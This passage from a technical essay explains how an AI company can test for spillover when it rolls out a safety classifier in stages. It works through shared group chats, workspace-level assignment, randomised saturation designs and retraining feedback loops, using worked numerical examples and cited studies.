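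In one of Microsoft's experiments, a button on the msn.com homepage opened the Mail app instead of Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, probably because confused users kept trying it, then fell day by day as people learned what it did. A similar change during a staged rollout could be mistaken for spillover. Comparing the same users across stages therefore detects spillover reliably only if users' responses don't also change as they learn. Sadeghi and colleagues, who estimate long-term effects, need the opposite assumption, and they acknowledge that spillover could bias their estimates.

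### Holding the share constant

A company can check for these problems by keeping the share at, say, 25% for two weeks instead of one and running the test on the two weeks as if they were separate stages. Nobody's assignment changes, so spillover that has already settled can't change the gap. If the test rejects anyway, a later rejection between 25% and 50% could have the same cause.

The check can miss a small change, so passing it doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. Comparing the sizes of the changes is more informative. Suppose the gap is −6.0 in the first week at 25%, −5.8 in the second week and −3.4 in the first week at 50%. If the 95% confidence interval for the change between the two weeks at 25% runs from −0.3 to +0.7, even a drift of +0.7 would explain less than a third of the change of 2.4 that followed.

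The check can detect only problems that arise while the share is constant. If a news story broke or the company retuned a classifier in the week of the expansion, the check would miss it. The company therefore also needs a dated record of changes to the mitigation and of major outside events.

Slow spillover can also make the check reject. Boyarsky and colleagues note that spillover may take time to settle, and that stages should be long enough to allow this. If treated users gradually stop passing on harmful prompts, the gap may keep changing for weeks after the company reaches 25%. A rejection could then mean either that the assumptions are wrong or that spillover from the last expansion hasn't settled yet.

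*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) develops a direct test for carry-over in experiments that switch a whole service between treatment and control. The test checks whether assignments made more than a given number of periods ago still affect outcomes. A staged rollout with nested assignment never takes the mitigation away, so it doesn't provide the data for this test.

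But a staged rollout does allow another comparison, among treated users. At the 25% stage, some of them have had the mitigation since the 10% stage and others have just received it, and the company chose both groups at random. If there is neither spillover nor carry-over, shuffling the labels "early" and "new" among these users gives a valid test. If the groups' average outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the difference probably comes from having had the mitigation for longer. Sadeghi and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses the same comparison. They preferred their own partly because the earlier method requires groups to start treatment at different times, which happens in a staged rollout anyway.

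| Cause of a changing gap | Gap while the share is constant | Early versus newly treated users |
|---|---|---|
| Retuned classifier | Changes only if the company retunes it during this period | Usually no difference |
| News event | Changes only if the event happens during this period | Usually no difference |
| Adaptation to refusals | Changes while users are still adapting | Different outcomes |
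| Slow spillover | Changes until the spillover settles | Little or no difference |
| Fast spillover | Stays the same | Little or no difference |

If the gap keeps changing while the share is constant, the company can wait and repeat the check, but this leaves three-quarters of users without the mitigation for longer. It can instead shuffle histories between users, because that test stays valid when the mitigation's effect changes over time.

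## When users share conversations or workspaces

Several people may take part in one conversation with a chatbot, and an employer may want all its staff to get a mitigation on the same day. Whether a spillover test stays valid then depends on how the AI company assigned the mitigation and how it counts outcomes. If it assigned accounts independently, shuffling assignments between accounts is still valid, but a rejection may show only that control users read mitigated replies. If it assigned whole workspaces, shuffling assignments between accounts is invalid. If two users' outcomes come from the same conversation, comparing users across stages can produce too many false rejections. These conclusions are deduced from the tests' assumptions, not taken from published results, and the examples are invented.

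### Control users who read mitigated replies

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes conversations that up to 20 people could join by a shared link. For each reply, ChatGPT picked a model based on the prompt and on the models available to the person it was answering. Two members could therefore get replies from different models, and everyone in the chat could read both.

When a mitigation is assigned by account, a control user who shares a chat with a treated user also reads the mitigated replies. The control user's outcomes may then depend on the treated user's assignment, in which case the no-spillover hypothesis is false even if neither user changes their behaviour.

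The test is still valid, because validity concerns only what happens when the hypothesis is true, and the redraws still follow the company's assignment rule. But a rejection is harder to interpret. Suppose each member of a two-person chat gets three harmful completions a week without the mitigation and none with it. If the company counts all harmful completions in the chat for both members, a control user's count is six when the other member is untreated and three when the other is treated. With enough such chats, the test will reject even though no control user has done anything differently.

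The company could count only the replies to each user's own messages, which gives three in both cases. But this doesn't always remove the problem, because an earlier refusal stays in the conversation and may make the model more likely to refuse the next person's request. Some protections also apply to the whole chat by design. OpenAI says that ChatGPT reduces sensitive content for everyone in a group chat if someone under 18 takes part.

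Counting only the conversations that each user holds alone is a better way to find out whether people behave differently. ChatGPT did not use personal memory in group chats or create memories from them, so a group chat could not affect a member's private conversations through that feature. If private conversations still become less harmful when a user's chat partners get the mitigation, the most likely explanation is that people are passing on fewer harmful prompts. If private conversations become more harmful, users may be retrying requests there that failed in the group. The company should therefore also measure total harm across group and private chats, since moving a request from one chat to another doesn't increase harm overall.

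Mixed chats still matter for estimating the mitigation's effect, because they narrow the gap between treated and control users. But the company can count them directly, so it doesn't need a randomisation test to detect them.

OpenAI and Microsoft are withdrawing group chats from their consumer chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join one since 9 July 2026, although existing members outside the UK can keep writing while messaging remains enabled. Microsoft announced a similar Copilot feature for up to 32 people in *Human Centered AI* (2025) and began withdrawing it on 18 August 2026, according to its *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*.

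Workplace products still offer shared conversations. Microsoft has a public preview of Copilot in Teams group chats. Copilot answers using the data of the person who asked, and the whole group sees the answer. If the answer uses sources that some members can't open, the person who asked must approve it before the group sees it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a product, in beta since June 2026, that puts one Claude in each Slack channel for everyone there to use.

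In Claude Tag, treatment is hard to define for a single account. Anthropic's *How it works* explains that anyone in a channel can redirect a task by replying in its thread, and that Claude acts in channels under its own accounts, not the requester's. If a treated user starts a task and a control user redirects it, the outcome can't be attributed to either user alone. Assigning whole channels to treatment or control would avoid this problem, but Claude saves notes from public channels for the whole workspace, and those notes can affect its work in every other channel. Only assigning the whole workspace keeps the notes within one unit.

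### Workspaces that get the mitigation together

*Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (Ba, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn randomises whole contracts to meet business customers' demand for "same account same experience". LinkedIn still measures outcomes for the individual users, or seats, within each contract.

A spillover test then has to shuffle treatment assignments among contracts or workspaces, not among accounts. Suppose a company has eight workspaces with two accounts each and treats four of them. Suppose also that there is no spillover and the mitigation works perfectly, so each treated account has no harmful completions and each control account has one. The analyst makes one account in each workspace focal and the other auxiliary.

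| Workspaces | Focal account | Colleague's account | Harmful completions in focal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four treated | Treated | Treated | 0 |
| Four control | Control | Control | 1 |

Focal accounts with treated colleagues average one fewer harmful completion than those with untreated colleagues. There are 70 ways to shuffle the eight colleagues' assignments one account at a time, and only the actual arrangement and its reverse give a difference that large. The p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, so the analyst reports spillover. But the difference is the mitigation's direct effect on the accounts that received it. The test would reject the true hypothesis of no spillover whichever four workspaces the company had treated.

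The company's assignment rule could not have produced the other 69 arrangements, because each puts a treated account in the same workspace as an untreated one. Once the analyst holds the focal accounts' assignments fixed, only one arrangement is possible, so the correct p-value is 1. This test is valid, but it can't detect spillover inside a workspace.

A better statistic doesn't solve this. Athey et al.'s covariance, which adjusts for each focal account's own assignment, is zero in this example, so it gives no false alarm. But it would also be zero if colleagues had a large effect on one another, because every focal account has the same assignment as its colleague.

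The company can still test for spillover between workspaces. The analyst picks some workspaces as focal, keeps the assignment of every account in them fixed, and shuffles the other workspaces' assignments. The candidate exposure could be the share of a workspace's outside contacts who are treated. If eight focal workspaces are each linked to one auxiliary workspace, the arithmetic is the same as for the eight linked pairs of accounts. In a nested rollout, the company gives each workspace one random number and the analyst shuffles whole workspace histories. The proof for accounts then applies to workspaces.

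Shuffling accounts would cause false alarms here too, because colleagues tend to behave alike. Suppose there are 100 focal workspaces, each with ten accounts that have identical outcomes. Each focal workspace's outside contacts are all in a single auxiliary workspace, and the company treats half of the auxiliary workspaces. An analyst who shuffles accounts counts 1,000 outcomes as separate evidence when there are only 100. Without spillover, the standard deviation of the difference in means is about 3.2 times what the analyst would estimate from the shuffles, and a test at the 5% level rejects about 54% of the time.

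A test for spillover between workspaces needs enough links between them. Athey and colleagues warn that randomising clusters severely reduces power when few links run between clusters. But having few links also makes clusters useful for estimating a treatment's total effect, because most spillover then stays among people with the same assignment. A company that assigns the mitigation by workspace may therefore get a better estimate of the effect of full release but learn less about how much of that effect comes from spillover.

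Workspaces also differ in size. At LinkedIn, a small business may have two to ten seats under its contract and a multinational 10,000 or more. The shuffles are still valid with unequal sizes if every workspace had the same chance of each assignment history. But if the statistic averages over accounts, one multinational can determine the result. The analyst can instead give each workspace equal weight, as long as that choice is in the plan beforehand.

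Companies sometimes try to correct the imbalance before an experiment starts, which can complicate the test. Microsoft's SeedFinder tries hundreds of random splits and picks the one that best balances the groups on earlier data. This makes well-balanced splits more likely than others, so ordinary shuffles no longer match how the groups were assigned. The analyst would have to repeat the search for every redraw and keep only the few results that left the focal workspaces' assignments unchanged.

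It is easier to sort workspaces into groups of similar size beforehand, randomise within each group, and shuffle assignments within the same groups. If the groups are pairs with one treated member each, both members must be focal or both auxiliary, because fixing one member's assignment determines the other's. Microsoft tried pairing organisations and lost more than half the data in the tests it analysed. New customers had no pair, and when one member of a pair did not appear, the analysts had to drop the other.

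The analyst should also keep accounts that become inactive in the analysis. LinkedIn analyses only seats that are active during an experiment, and Ba and colleagues note that a bad feature can look good if it drives away all but the most enthusiastic users in each contract. They therefore check the number of seats in each group as well as the number of contracts. In a spillover test, choosing focal accounts from those still active would make the choice depend on the treatment. Choosing them from a list made before the first stage avoids this.

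### Accounts with the same outcome

When two people hold all their conversations together, and the company counts harm in every conversation an account takes part in, both accounts have the same outcome. Tests that shuffle assignments between units remain valid because they hold the focal outcomes fixed and don't require them to be independent. But duplicate outcomes add little information, so the tests have less power than the number of accounts suggests.

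The test that swaps stages within pairs is more vulnerable, because it requires the noise in users' outcomes to be independent. Suppose that the same four of the eight two-account workspaces have the mitigation at both stages, and that colleagues hold all their conversations together. The analyst matches both accounts in each treated workspace with the two accounts in one control workspace. This gives eight pairs of accounts, but only four separate changes in the gap, each counted twice.

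Suppose the four changes are the same size, and without spillover each is equally likely to be a rise or a fall. All four then go in the same direction with probability 2/16, or 12.5%. When they do, an analyst who treats the eight pairs as independent gets a p-value of 2/256, or 0.008, and rejects the hypothesis of no spillover. The test therefore rejects a true hypothesis 12.5% of the time, more than the intended maximum of 5%.

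The remedy is to toss one coin for each pair of workspaces. The p-value is then 2/16, which correctly shows that four pairs are too few to reject at the 5% level. If conversations connect users in different pairs, the analyst must toss one coin for each group of connected pairs. If most of a product's users are connected through chains of shared conversations, this could leave one enormous group and no usable test.

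### Spillover beyond the shared conversation

A company that knows its control users read mitigated replies may want to know whether spillover goes any further. Athey and colleagues provide a test that allows a user's direct contacts to have any effect at all. If contacts are people who share a conversation, the hypothesis for a staged rollout is

$$Y_{i,k}(w)=Y_{i,k}(\tilde w)\quad\text{whenever } w_j=\tilde w_j \text{ for user } i \text{ and all of } i\text{'s contacts}.$$

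It requires a user's outcomes to depend only on the assignment histories of that user and the people they share conversations with.

To make this hypothesis sharp, the analyst holds more assignments fixed. Suppose user A shares a conversation with B, and B shares another with C, but A and C share none. If A is focal, the analyst holds A's and B's assignments fixed and redraws C's. B is what Athey and colleagues call a buffer unit, a non-focal user with at least one focal contact. Only non-focal users with no focal contacts, like C, are auxiliary. The statistic relates focal users' outcomes to the treatment of their contacts' contacts.

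If A's outcomes depend on whether C has the mitigation, its effect must extend beyond A's own conversations. For example, B may have learned from C's refused requests that a prompt no longer works and stopped suggesting it to A.

Athey and colleagues also show how to test for spillover through one network while allowing for effects through another. A company could allow for any effect between people who share conversations, then test for spillover between people who work on the same project but never share a conversation. Everyone who shares a conversation with a focal user becomes a buffer unit, and the analyst redraws the assignments of users who are neither focal nor buffer units.

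If the list of contacts omits a conversation that A and C share, these tests can lead to a false conclusion, because the analyst will redraw C's assignment and may mistake mitigated replies in that conversation for more distant spillover. In a test of the full no-spillover hypothesis, the same omission would only reduce power. Athey and colleagues suggest that a test for more distant spillover can be read as checking whether the network captures all the connections.

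Users who start sharing conversations during the rollout are a likely source of such mistakes. Nobody new can join ChatGPT's remaining group chats, so a list of members drawn up after 9 July 2026 covers everyone who could take part. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel can join any thread there, so the analyst could treat everyone in the channel as a contact. But people can still join new channels during the rollout.

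Nested assignment causes no further difficulty. The analyst picks focal users and shuffles whole histories as in Han and colleagues' test, but also holds the buffer units' histories fixed.

The main drawback is low power, because distant effects are usually smaller and buffer units use up much of the sample. Suppose every user has four contacts and the analyst makes a random half of all users focal. A user is auxiliary only if that user and all four contacts are non-focal, so about 3% of users qualify. If only one user in ten is focal, about 59% qualify. The analyst should therefore choose far fewer focal users than in an ordinary spillover test.

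### Varying the share treated between workspaces

To study spillover inside workspaces, a company has to treat some accounts in a workspace and not others. Randomizing accounts individually isn't very informative in large workspaces, because they all end up with nearly the same share of accounts treated. At the 25% stage, the treated share in workspaces of 100 accounts has a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points.

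A randomised saturation design deliberately creates larger differences between workspaces in the share of accounts treated. The company randomly assigns each workspace a share, such as 20% or 60%, then randomly picks which accounts to treat. If untreated accounts in the 60% workspaces have fewer harmful completions than those in the 20% workspaces, treating other accounts in their workspace probably affects them.

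In *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, Liu, Shaikh and Zhong develop a test for this design. To compare two shares, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Before the assignment, decide how many focal accounts to use in each workspace. The number must be no larger than the number that would be untreated under either share.
2. After the assignment, randomly pick that many untreated accounts in each workspace that has one of the two shares.
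3. Average the focal accounts' outcomes within each workspace, and compute the difference between workspaces with the higher and the lower share.
4. Shuffle the two shares among these workspaces, recompute the difference each time, and calculate the p-value.

In workspaces of five accounts, a 60% share leaves two accounts untreated and a 20% share leaves four, so the analyst can use two focal accounts in each. Any given pair is equally likely to be focal under either share. At 60%, the probability that the pair are the two untreated accounts is 1/10. At 20%, both are untreated with probability 3/5, and the analyst picks them at random from the four untreated accounts with probability 1/6, which also gives 1/10. The analyst therefore can't infer a workspace's share from which accounts are focal, and every shuffle of the shares across workspaces is equally likely.

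Three simpler procedures fail. Redrawing the whole assignment would sometimes treat a focal account, and nobody has observed that account's outcome with the mitigation. Shuffling the shares between individual accounts would give colleagues in one workspace different shares, which the design never does. Averaging the outcomes of all the untreated accounts in each workspace and then shuffling workspaces isn't generally valid either, because the share treated also determines which accounts are in the average.

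The test needs enough workspaces to make a small p-value possible. With two workspaces at each of the two shares, there are only six ways to assign the workspaces, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6. With ten at each share, there are 184,756 ways.

Liu, Shaikh and Zhong assume that workspaces don't affect one another and that only the number of treated colleagues matters, not which ones are treated. If either assumption is wrong, a rejection may not mean that the difference between 20% and 60% caused the spillover. But as with the other tests that compare two exposures, a wrong assumption doesn't make the test more likely to detect spillover when there is none.

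Spillover within small groups can be large. In the Philadelphia attendance trial, Basse and colleagues estimated that informing parents about one child's absences also reduced another child's absences in the same household by about one day (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.70 days). That was nearly as large as the effect on the child whose absences were reported. Colleagues may influence each other much less than siblings do, so a company can't use this estimate to predict spillover among its own users.

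Liu, Shaikh and Zhong applied their own test to an experiment in Malawi that offered cash transfers to different shares of schoolgirls in different areas. They examined school enrolment, English reading ability, marriage and pregnancy among girls without an offer. The data covered 664 girls in 41 areas. No schoolgirl got an offer in 14 of the areas, and about a third, two-thirds or all of them did in nine areas each. None of the tests found spillover that was significant at the 5% level, but with so few areas, this is weak evidence that there was none.

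The choice of test matters when there are few groups. In their simulations, based on the same data, their test rejected the null hypothesis between 4.7% and 5.3% of the time when there was no spillover, depending on the outcome. An ordinary regression with standard errors adjusted for clustering rejected it between 6% and 12.3% of the time. A company with a few dozen business customers in its experiment could also get too many false positives from such a regression.

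The method can also test whether spillover exceeds a chosen size. For example, the hypothesis might be that moving a workspace from 20% to 60% treated adds at most one harmful completion to any untreated account. To test it, the analyst adds one to the outcomes of workspaces that a shuffle moves from 20% to 60%, and subtracts one from those it moves the other way. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that at least one account exceeds the limit, but not that the average does.

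Using more than two shares can show how spillover changes as more colleagues are treated, but leaves fewer workspaces at each share. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong simulated four shares, with the outcome falling steadily by a total of 20 percentage points from the lowest share to the highest. Comparing only the lowest and highest shares detected the decline 67% of the time, while testing all four together detected it 47% of the time. A company that expects spillover to grow steadily should therefore use two widely spaced shares. If harm might first fall and then rise as more colleagues are treated, it could be the same at those two shares, so the company would also need shares in between.

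The company could combine this design with nested stages by randomly assigning each workspace a path, such as 10% then 20%, or 10% then 60%, and letting every treated account keep the mitigation. The analyst would pick focal accounts from those still untreated at the last stage and shuffle whole paths between workspaces. This test excludes workspaces that reach 100% because they have no untreated accounts left.

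Customers who want all their staff to have the same experience may object to a mitigation that applies to only some users in a workspace. Microsoft advises experimenters to ask whether a feature really needs to be the same for all colleagues, as a chat window does, and to randomise individual users if it doesn't. A classifier that blocks a few dangerous requests is much less noticeable than a missing chat window, so a company may be able to apply it to only part of a workspace. A stricter model that refuses ordinary work for half of a team would be harder to justify.

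## When users' data retrain a shared model or classifier

Two users who never share a conversation can still affect each other if the company trains its systems on both their logs. Shuffling assignments between users remains valid, but it can't detect this spillover because the retrained system serves everyone. To detect it, the company has to train several versions on logs from separate groups of users and randomly assign users to versions.

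### How one user's logs reach everyone

The path from one user's logs to everybody's chatbot is called a data loop. With a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, it works like this:

1. A treated user asks for something dangerous and the classifier blocks it. The log shows a refusal, where a control user's log would show a harmful reply.
2. The log joins a pool with everyone else's.
3. The company uses the pool to retrain the chat model or the classifier, or to reset the classifier's threshold, which is the score above which it blocks.
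4. The new version replaces the old one for all users of that system.

Even changing the threshold can spread the effects of one user's treatment to others. Suppose the company sets the threshold so that the classifier blocks the 10 highest-scoring conversations in every 10,000. Treated users whose requests fail then rephrase them in new conversations, and 15 in every 10,000 now score above the threshold. The company raises the threshold to get back to 10, so 5 in every 10,000 conversations get through that the classifier would have blocked before.

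A new version of the classifier changes outcomes only for users who have the classifier, so this spillover occurs between treated users. If the company retrains the chat model, control users get the new version too.

The mitigation can also change which prompts enter the pool. In Li's hypothetical example, users who get excellent replies move on to harder tasks, so in the second round the better model receives 80 difficult requests and the other model receives 10. Refusals could likewise change what treated users ask next.

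Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, write a user's outcome at time $t$ as

$$Y_{it}(z_i,d_t),$$

where $z_i$ is the user's own treatment and $d_t$ is the training data available at that time. Since $d_t$ depends on everyone's treatment, the no-spillover hypothesis is false as soon as a change in the data changes anyone else's outcome.

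### Why shuffling users gives a p-value of 1

The natural candidate exposure for a data loop is the share of other users who have the mitigation. If $N_k$ of the $n$ users are treated at stage $k$, this is

$$H_{i,k}=\frac{N_k-W_{i,k}}{n-1}.$$

Shuffling whole histories among the auxiliary users never changes it:

1. The test holds each focal user's own history fixed, so $W_{i,k}$ stays the same.
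2. A shuffle passes the same histories around, so $N_k$ stays the same at every stage.
3. Each focal user's exposure is therefore the same in every shuffle, and so are the outcomes.
4. The statistic uses only these quantities, so all $B$ shuffles give exactly the observed value.

Ties count as extreme, so the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+B}{B+1}=1.$$

A retraining loop that doubled every user's harmful completions would still give a p-value of 1. This follows from Han and colleagues' formula for the p-value, though they don't state it.

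Measuring exposure in more detail doesn't help. The analyst could use the share of training conversations that come from treated users. This share changes when a shuffle gives the mitigation to heavier users, but it is still the same for every focal user. If the test statistic is the focal users' average change in outcome multiplied by the change in exposure, the p-value depends only on which assignments have the larger exposure. The test then rejects at most 5% of the time, however strong the feedback loop is.

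Redrawing assignments from scratch at a single stage has the same problem. The treated share then varies by chance from one draw to the next, but it's still the same for everyone within a draw, and with a million auxiliary accounts at the 10% stage its standard deviation is only 0.03 percentage points.

The test can't detect a retraining loop that depends only on how many users are treated, because the loop affects focal users identically in every shuffle. For the same reason, the loop can't produce false evidence of spillover between contacts when a company uses a contact list to test the no-spillover hypothesis.

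Some feedback loops may be more local. Brennan and colleagues argue that in a very large recommender system, one user's data mostly affect recommendations to similar users. Logs in Welsh might mainly change how a classifier treats requests in Welsh, so the analyst could measure a user's exposure by the share of people writing in the same language who are treated. But as with large workspaces, those shares hardly differ between languages unless the company varies them on purpose.

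### Comparing stages while the system keeps learning

The test that compares the same users across stages can detect spillover caused by retraining on users' data, but other changes to the system can produce the same result.

Suppose treated users have 4 harmful completions per 10,000 conversations at both the 10% and 25% stages, while the rate for control users falls from 10 to 7. The company may have retrained the chat model on logs full of the classifier's refusals, and the model learned to refuse more. Or it may have released a safer chat model that it had finished training before the rollout began. Only the first is spillover, but the test would reject the hypothesis of no spillover in both cases. It would also reject that hypothesis if the company retrained on new logs and the model improved for reasons unrelated to the mitigation.

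Retraining on users' data also breaks the assumption that outcomes depend only on current assignments. The version that serves users at the 50% stage may have been trained on logs collected at the 10% stage. If the gap in outcomes between treated and untreated users changes between the 25% and 50% stages, the company can't assume that doubling the share of treated users caused the change.

Freezing the model and classifier during the rollout would keep some users' data from affecting others through retraining, but the company would then learn nothing about what happens once retraining resumes.

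### Evidence that data loops distort experiments

Brennan and colleagues use the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that arises when two algorithms in an experiment learn from each other's data, so that neither performs as it would alone.

A Meta experiment on short videos is probably the clearest live example. In *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System*, Guo, Naeff and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm that deliberately showed people videos on topics it had little data on. This exploration loses some views but produces useful data. For three weeks, a single model trained daily on everyone's data served both groups. The treated group gained an advantage of roughly 0.5% more plays, which then began to fade. For the next two weeks, each group had its own model trained on its own data, and the advantage grew again.

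Novelty could explain the fading, but it explains the later rise less easily. Still, this was one experiment, and both groups went through the two phases in the same order, so something else may have changed when the models separated.

A second live test assigned treatment by country, and 25% of countries received an algorithm that promoted recently published content. Brennan and colleagues found that users in control countries also consumed more recent content if their tastes were similar to those of users in treated countries. Among treated countries, the correlation between this similarity and consumption of recent content was close to zero. They caution that their before-and-after analysis isn't rigorous evidence of cause and effect.

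In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), of the games platform Roblox, report that a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards. They give no figures. Retraining may explain the difference, but creators also redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format.

Shared data can make the worse algorithm look better. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, simulated five algorithms that learned which of 11 items people liked. An algorithm that sometimes picked items at random came last when all five shared their data, but second when each learned only from its own.

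*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* explains when such reversals happen. A "greedy" algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a bad option, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its expected losses stay below a fixed limit, while the explorer's grow at least as fast as $\log T$. An A/B test would therefore favour the greedy algorithm, even though it would do far worse than the explorer if everyone had it. The test still picks the better algorithm when the other one is worse because it explores too much.

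The same paper proposes treating it as a warning sign in a staged rollout if the average outcome over all users gets worse as the apparently better algorithm takes over more traffic. A company could track total harm this way, but total harm can also rise because of a news story or an unrelated update, so this check has the same weakness as comparing stages.

### Separating or reweighting the data

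The obvious remedy is to train each group's system only on that group's data. Neither system then benefits from the other group's data, but each has less training data than it would at full release.

A small example based on Brennan and colleagues' model shows the trade-off. Suppose two recommendation algorithms differ only in the data they produce. Training on a full pool of data from the new algorithm adds 4 points to either algorithm's performance, and training on a full pool from the old one adds 2. At full release, the new algorithm would therefore perform 2 points better. If an experiment treats half the users and pools all the data, both algorithms gain 3 points and the measured difference is zero. If the data are kept separate, each algorithm learns from half a pool, so the new one gains 2 points and the old one gains 1, a difference of half the true effect.

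*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) offers a compromise in which both systems train on all the data, but each gives more weight to points that its own group was likely to produce. An extra model estimates the probability that each data point came from the treated group. Si first proposed this weighted training in 2023 and compared it with other methods in a simulated video service. The outcome below is the share of recommended videos that are short, in percentage points. In the last column, both groups had the same algorithm, so any significant difference was a false alarm.

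| Training data | Bias, 50% treated | Standard deviation, 50% treated | Bias, 20% treated | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4% |
| Separate | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Weighted | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 45% |
| None (frozen model) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 6% |

Weighted training had the least bias. Training on separate data worked fairly well when the groups were equal in size, but when 20% of users were treated, its bias was as large as that of training on pooled data.

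The 94% false-alarm rate matters most for designing a spillover test. Two models trained on different halves of the data differ by chance, and each model's quirks affect every user it serves. An ordinary t-test treats those users as independent, so it attributes chance differences between the models to the treatment. In Si's simulation, the t-test's standard error was about 0.1 points, but the estimates actually varied by 1.5 points.

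*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to measure the bias directly at Dable, a South Korean advertising company. For two days, a new bidding model handled all the experiment's traffic and kept retraining. This produced a reference model trained only on its own logs. For the next two days, frozen copies of the old and new models each handled half the traffic. The company then trained four versions of the new model on different selections of the resulting mixed logs. For three more days, the four versions and the reference model each handled 20% of the traffic, again without retraining.

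| Training logs | Cost per click, local currency (95% interval) | Share of ads clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 19.58 (13.33 to 32.16) | 1.19% |
| All logs pooled | 9.73 (5.95 to 20.08) | 3.13% |
| New model's own logs | 10.74 (7.08 to 16.59) | 2.58% |
| Pooled, without logs where the old model bid more | 20.02 (12.16 to 34.61) | 1.97% |
| Pooled, without logs where the models differed greatly on ad or price | 24.94 (10.78 to 131.49) | 0.79% |

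The goal was to match the reference model, so a lower cost or more clicks did not count as an improvement. Pooling all logs roughly halved the cost per click. But the version trained only on its own logs differed from the reference model almost as much, so pooling may not be the main cause of the difference. The reference model was also trained on data from earlier days than the others. The intervals overlap, and the experiment covered one advertiser on one ad exchange, with one training run per selection of logs. It shows how a company could measure the bias but gives little evidence of how large it usually is.

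### What carries over to safety classifiers

None of these studies tested a safety classifier, so applying their findings to one is an inference. The mechanism should carry over wherever a company trains on its users' logs. If a classifier is trained only on synthetic examples and its threshold is fixed, users' data would not change it.

A classifier may also benefit from control users' data, as a greedy algorithm can. It may need examples of harmful replies to learn what to block, and control users keep supplying them because the classifier doesn't block the replies they get. Suppose the chatbot would produce 1,000 harmful replies a month without the classifier, and the classifier blocks every harmful reply to treated users. With 10% of users treated, about 900 remain for the company to study. With 50% treated, about 500 remain, and at full release there are none. New kinds of misuse might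 then go unnoticed for longer, in which case the classifier would look better during the rollout than after several rounds of retraining at full release.

Other features of recommender systems apply less well to chatbots. Guo and colleagues could retrain daily because every play or skip is a ready-made label. With a chatbot, someone has to judge whether a reply was harmful, and a blocked request may have no reply to judge. Harm is also rare, so a day's logs might contain too few harmful examples to change a classifier much.

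The direction of the bias is uncertain too. Zheng and Zhao expect experiments to favour the existing recommender, because most of the training data come from its users. For a classifier, complaints about wrongful blocks may raise the threshold, while newly discovered harmful prompts may lower it.

Oh and colleagues' reference model would also be hard to copy because it requires giving the new system all the traffic at the start, which is the risk a staged rollout is meant to avoid.

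### A test with separate training pools

To restore the test, the company has to make the training data differ between users. It could do this at the 25% stage as follows:

1. Before the rollout, set aside some focal accounts whose logs will not train anything. Randomly divide the other accounts into 20 pools of equal size.
2. Randomly choose ten pools. Give the mitigation to half of the accounts in each of them and to nobody in the other ten.
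3. Train one version of the classifier on each pool, starting from the same model and using the same settings.
4. Randomly assign each focal account to one of the 20 versions.
5. Average the harmful completions of the focal accounts served by each version. The statistic is the mean for the ten pools with treated accounts minus the mean for the ten without.
6. Shuffle the labels "half treated" and "none treated" among the 20 pools, and recompute the statistic each time.

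The focal accounts keep the same assignment throughout, and all of them need the classifier switched on, or the different versions couldn't affect them. If users' data retrain the chat model rather than the classifier, the company would train 20 versions of the chat model instead.

If there were no spillover, a focal account's outcomes would be the same whichever ten pools had treated accounts. The company chose those pools at random, so all 184,756 possible choices were equally likely, and the test is valid. Chance differences between the versions don't affect its validity, because those differences stay the same in every shuffle.

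Shuffling the focal accounts between versions instead would be a mistake, because it would test whether the 20 versions behave differently. They almost certainly do, for the same reason that Si's separately trained models gave so many false alarms. This is also why one pool with treated accounts and one without would not be enough. The company needs at least four pools of each kind to get a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

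A rejection is fairly clear evidence of spillover through the data loop, because the company assigned focal accounts to versions at random, so people served by a version have no special connection to the accounts that trained it. At the 50% stage, the company can treat everyone in the ten chosen pools and still treat nobody in the others. This keeps the assignment nested and lets the company compare versions trained entirely on treated users' logs with versions trained on none.

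A simpler form of the test doesn't put the versions into service. The company runs all 20 on the same logged prompts, compares how many harmful requests each one would block, and then shuffles the pool labels as before. This can show that treating some users changes the classifier everyone else would get, but not how people would respond. Li proves that comparing models on the same prompts generally measures a different quantity from comparing them on live traffic, because users adapt to the replies they get.

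### What separate pools cost

Each of the 20 versions learns from a twentieth of the data. With 2 million conversations a month and 10 harmful ones per 10,000, the full pool contains 2,000 harmful conversations and each small pool about 100. The versions will be less accurate than one trained on all the data, and they will differ more by chance, which makes spillover harder to detect.

The test remains valid because all the pools are the same size, but the effect it finds may differ from that of a loop that uses the full pool. The company can make each version more accurate by training it on all the logs from before the rollout, which the mitigation can't have affected, plus the new logs from only one pool. This also makes the versions more alike, so it may hide a weak loop.

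Weaker classifiers also block fewer dangerous requests from the focal accounts. For a classifier that guards against weapons, this may be a good reason to run the test only on logged prompts.

Zheng and Zhao warn that keeping training data separate can be "prohibitively expensive". Jeunen writes that companies usually pool their data because a single database is simpler, large models need a lot of data, and businesses often care more about improving a metric than measuring an effect exactly. A company may be able to afford to train 20 versions of a small classifier. With a leading chat model, it could fine-tune 20 copies but almost certainly couldn't afford to train 20 versions from scratch.

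The results also take time. If a company collects logs for four weeks, spends a week labelling them and training the versions, and then observes the focal accounts for two weeks, it gets its first result after seven weeks. A loop that builds up over several rounds of retraining would take longer to appear. A rollout with weekly stages would have reached everyone by then, unless the company held back the ten untreated pools.

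## How much spillover the test can detect

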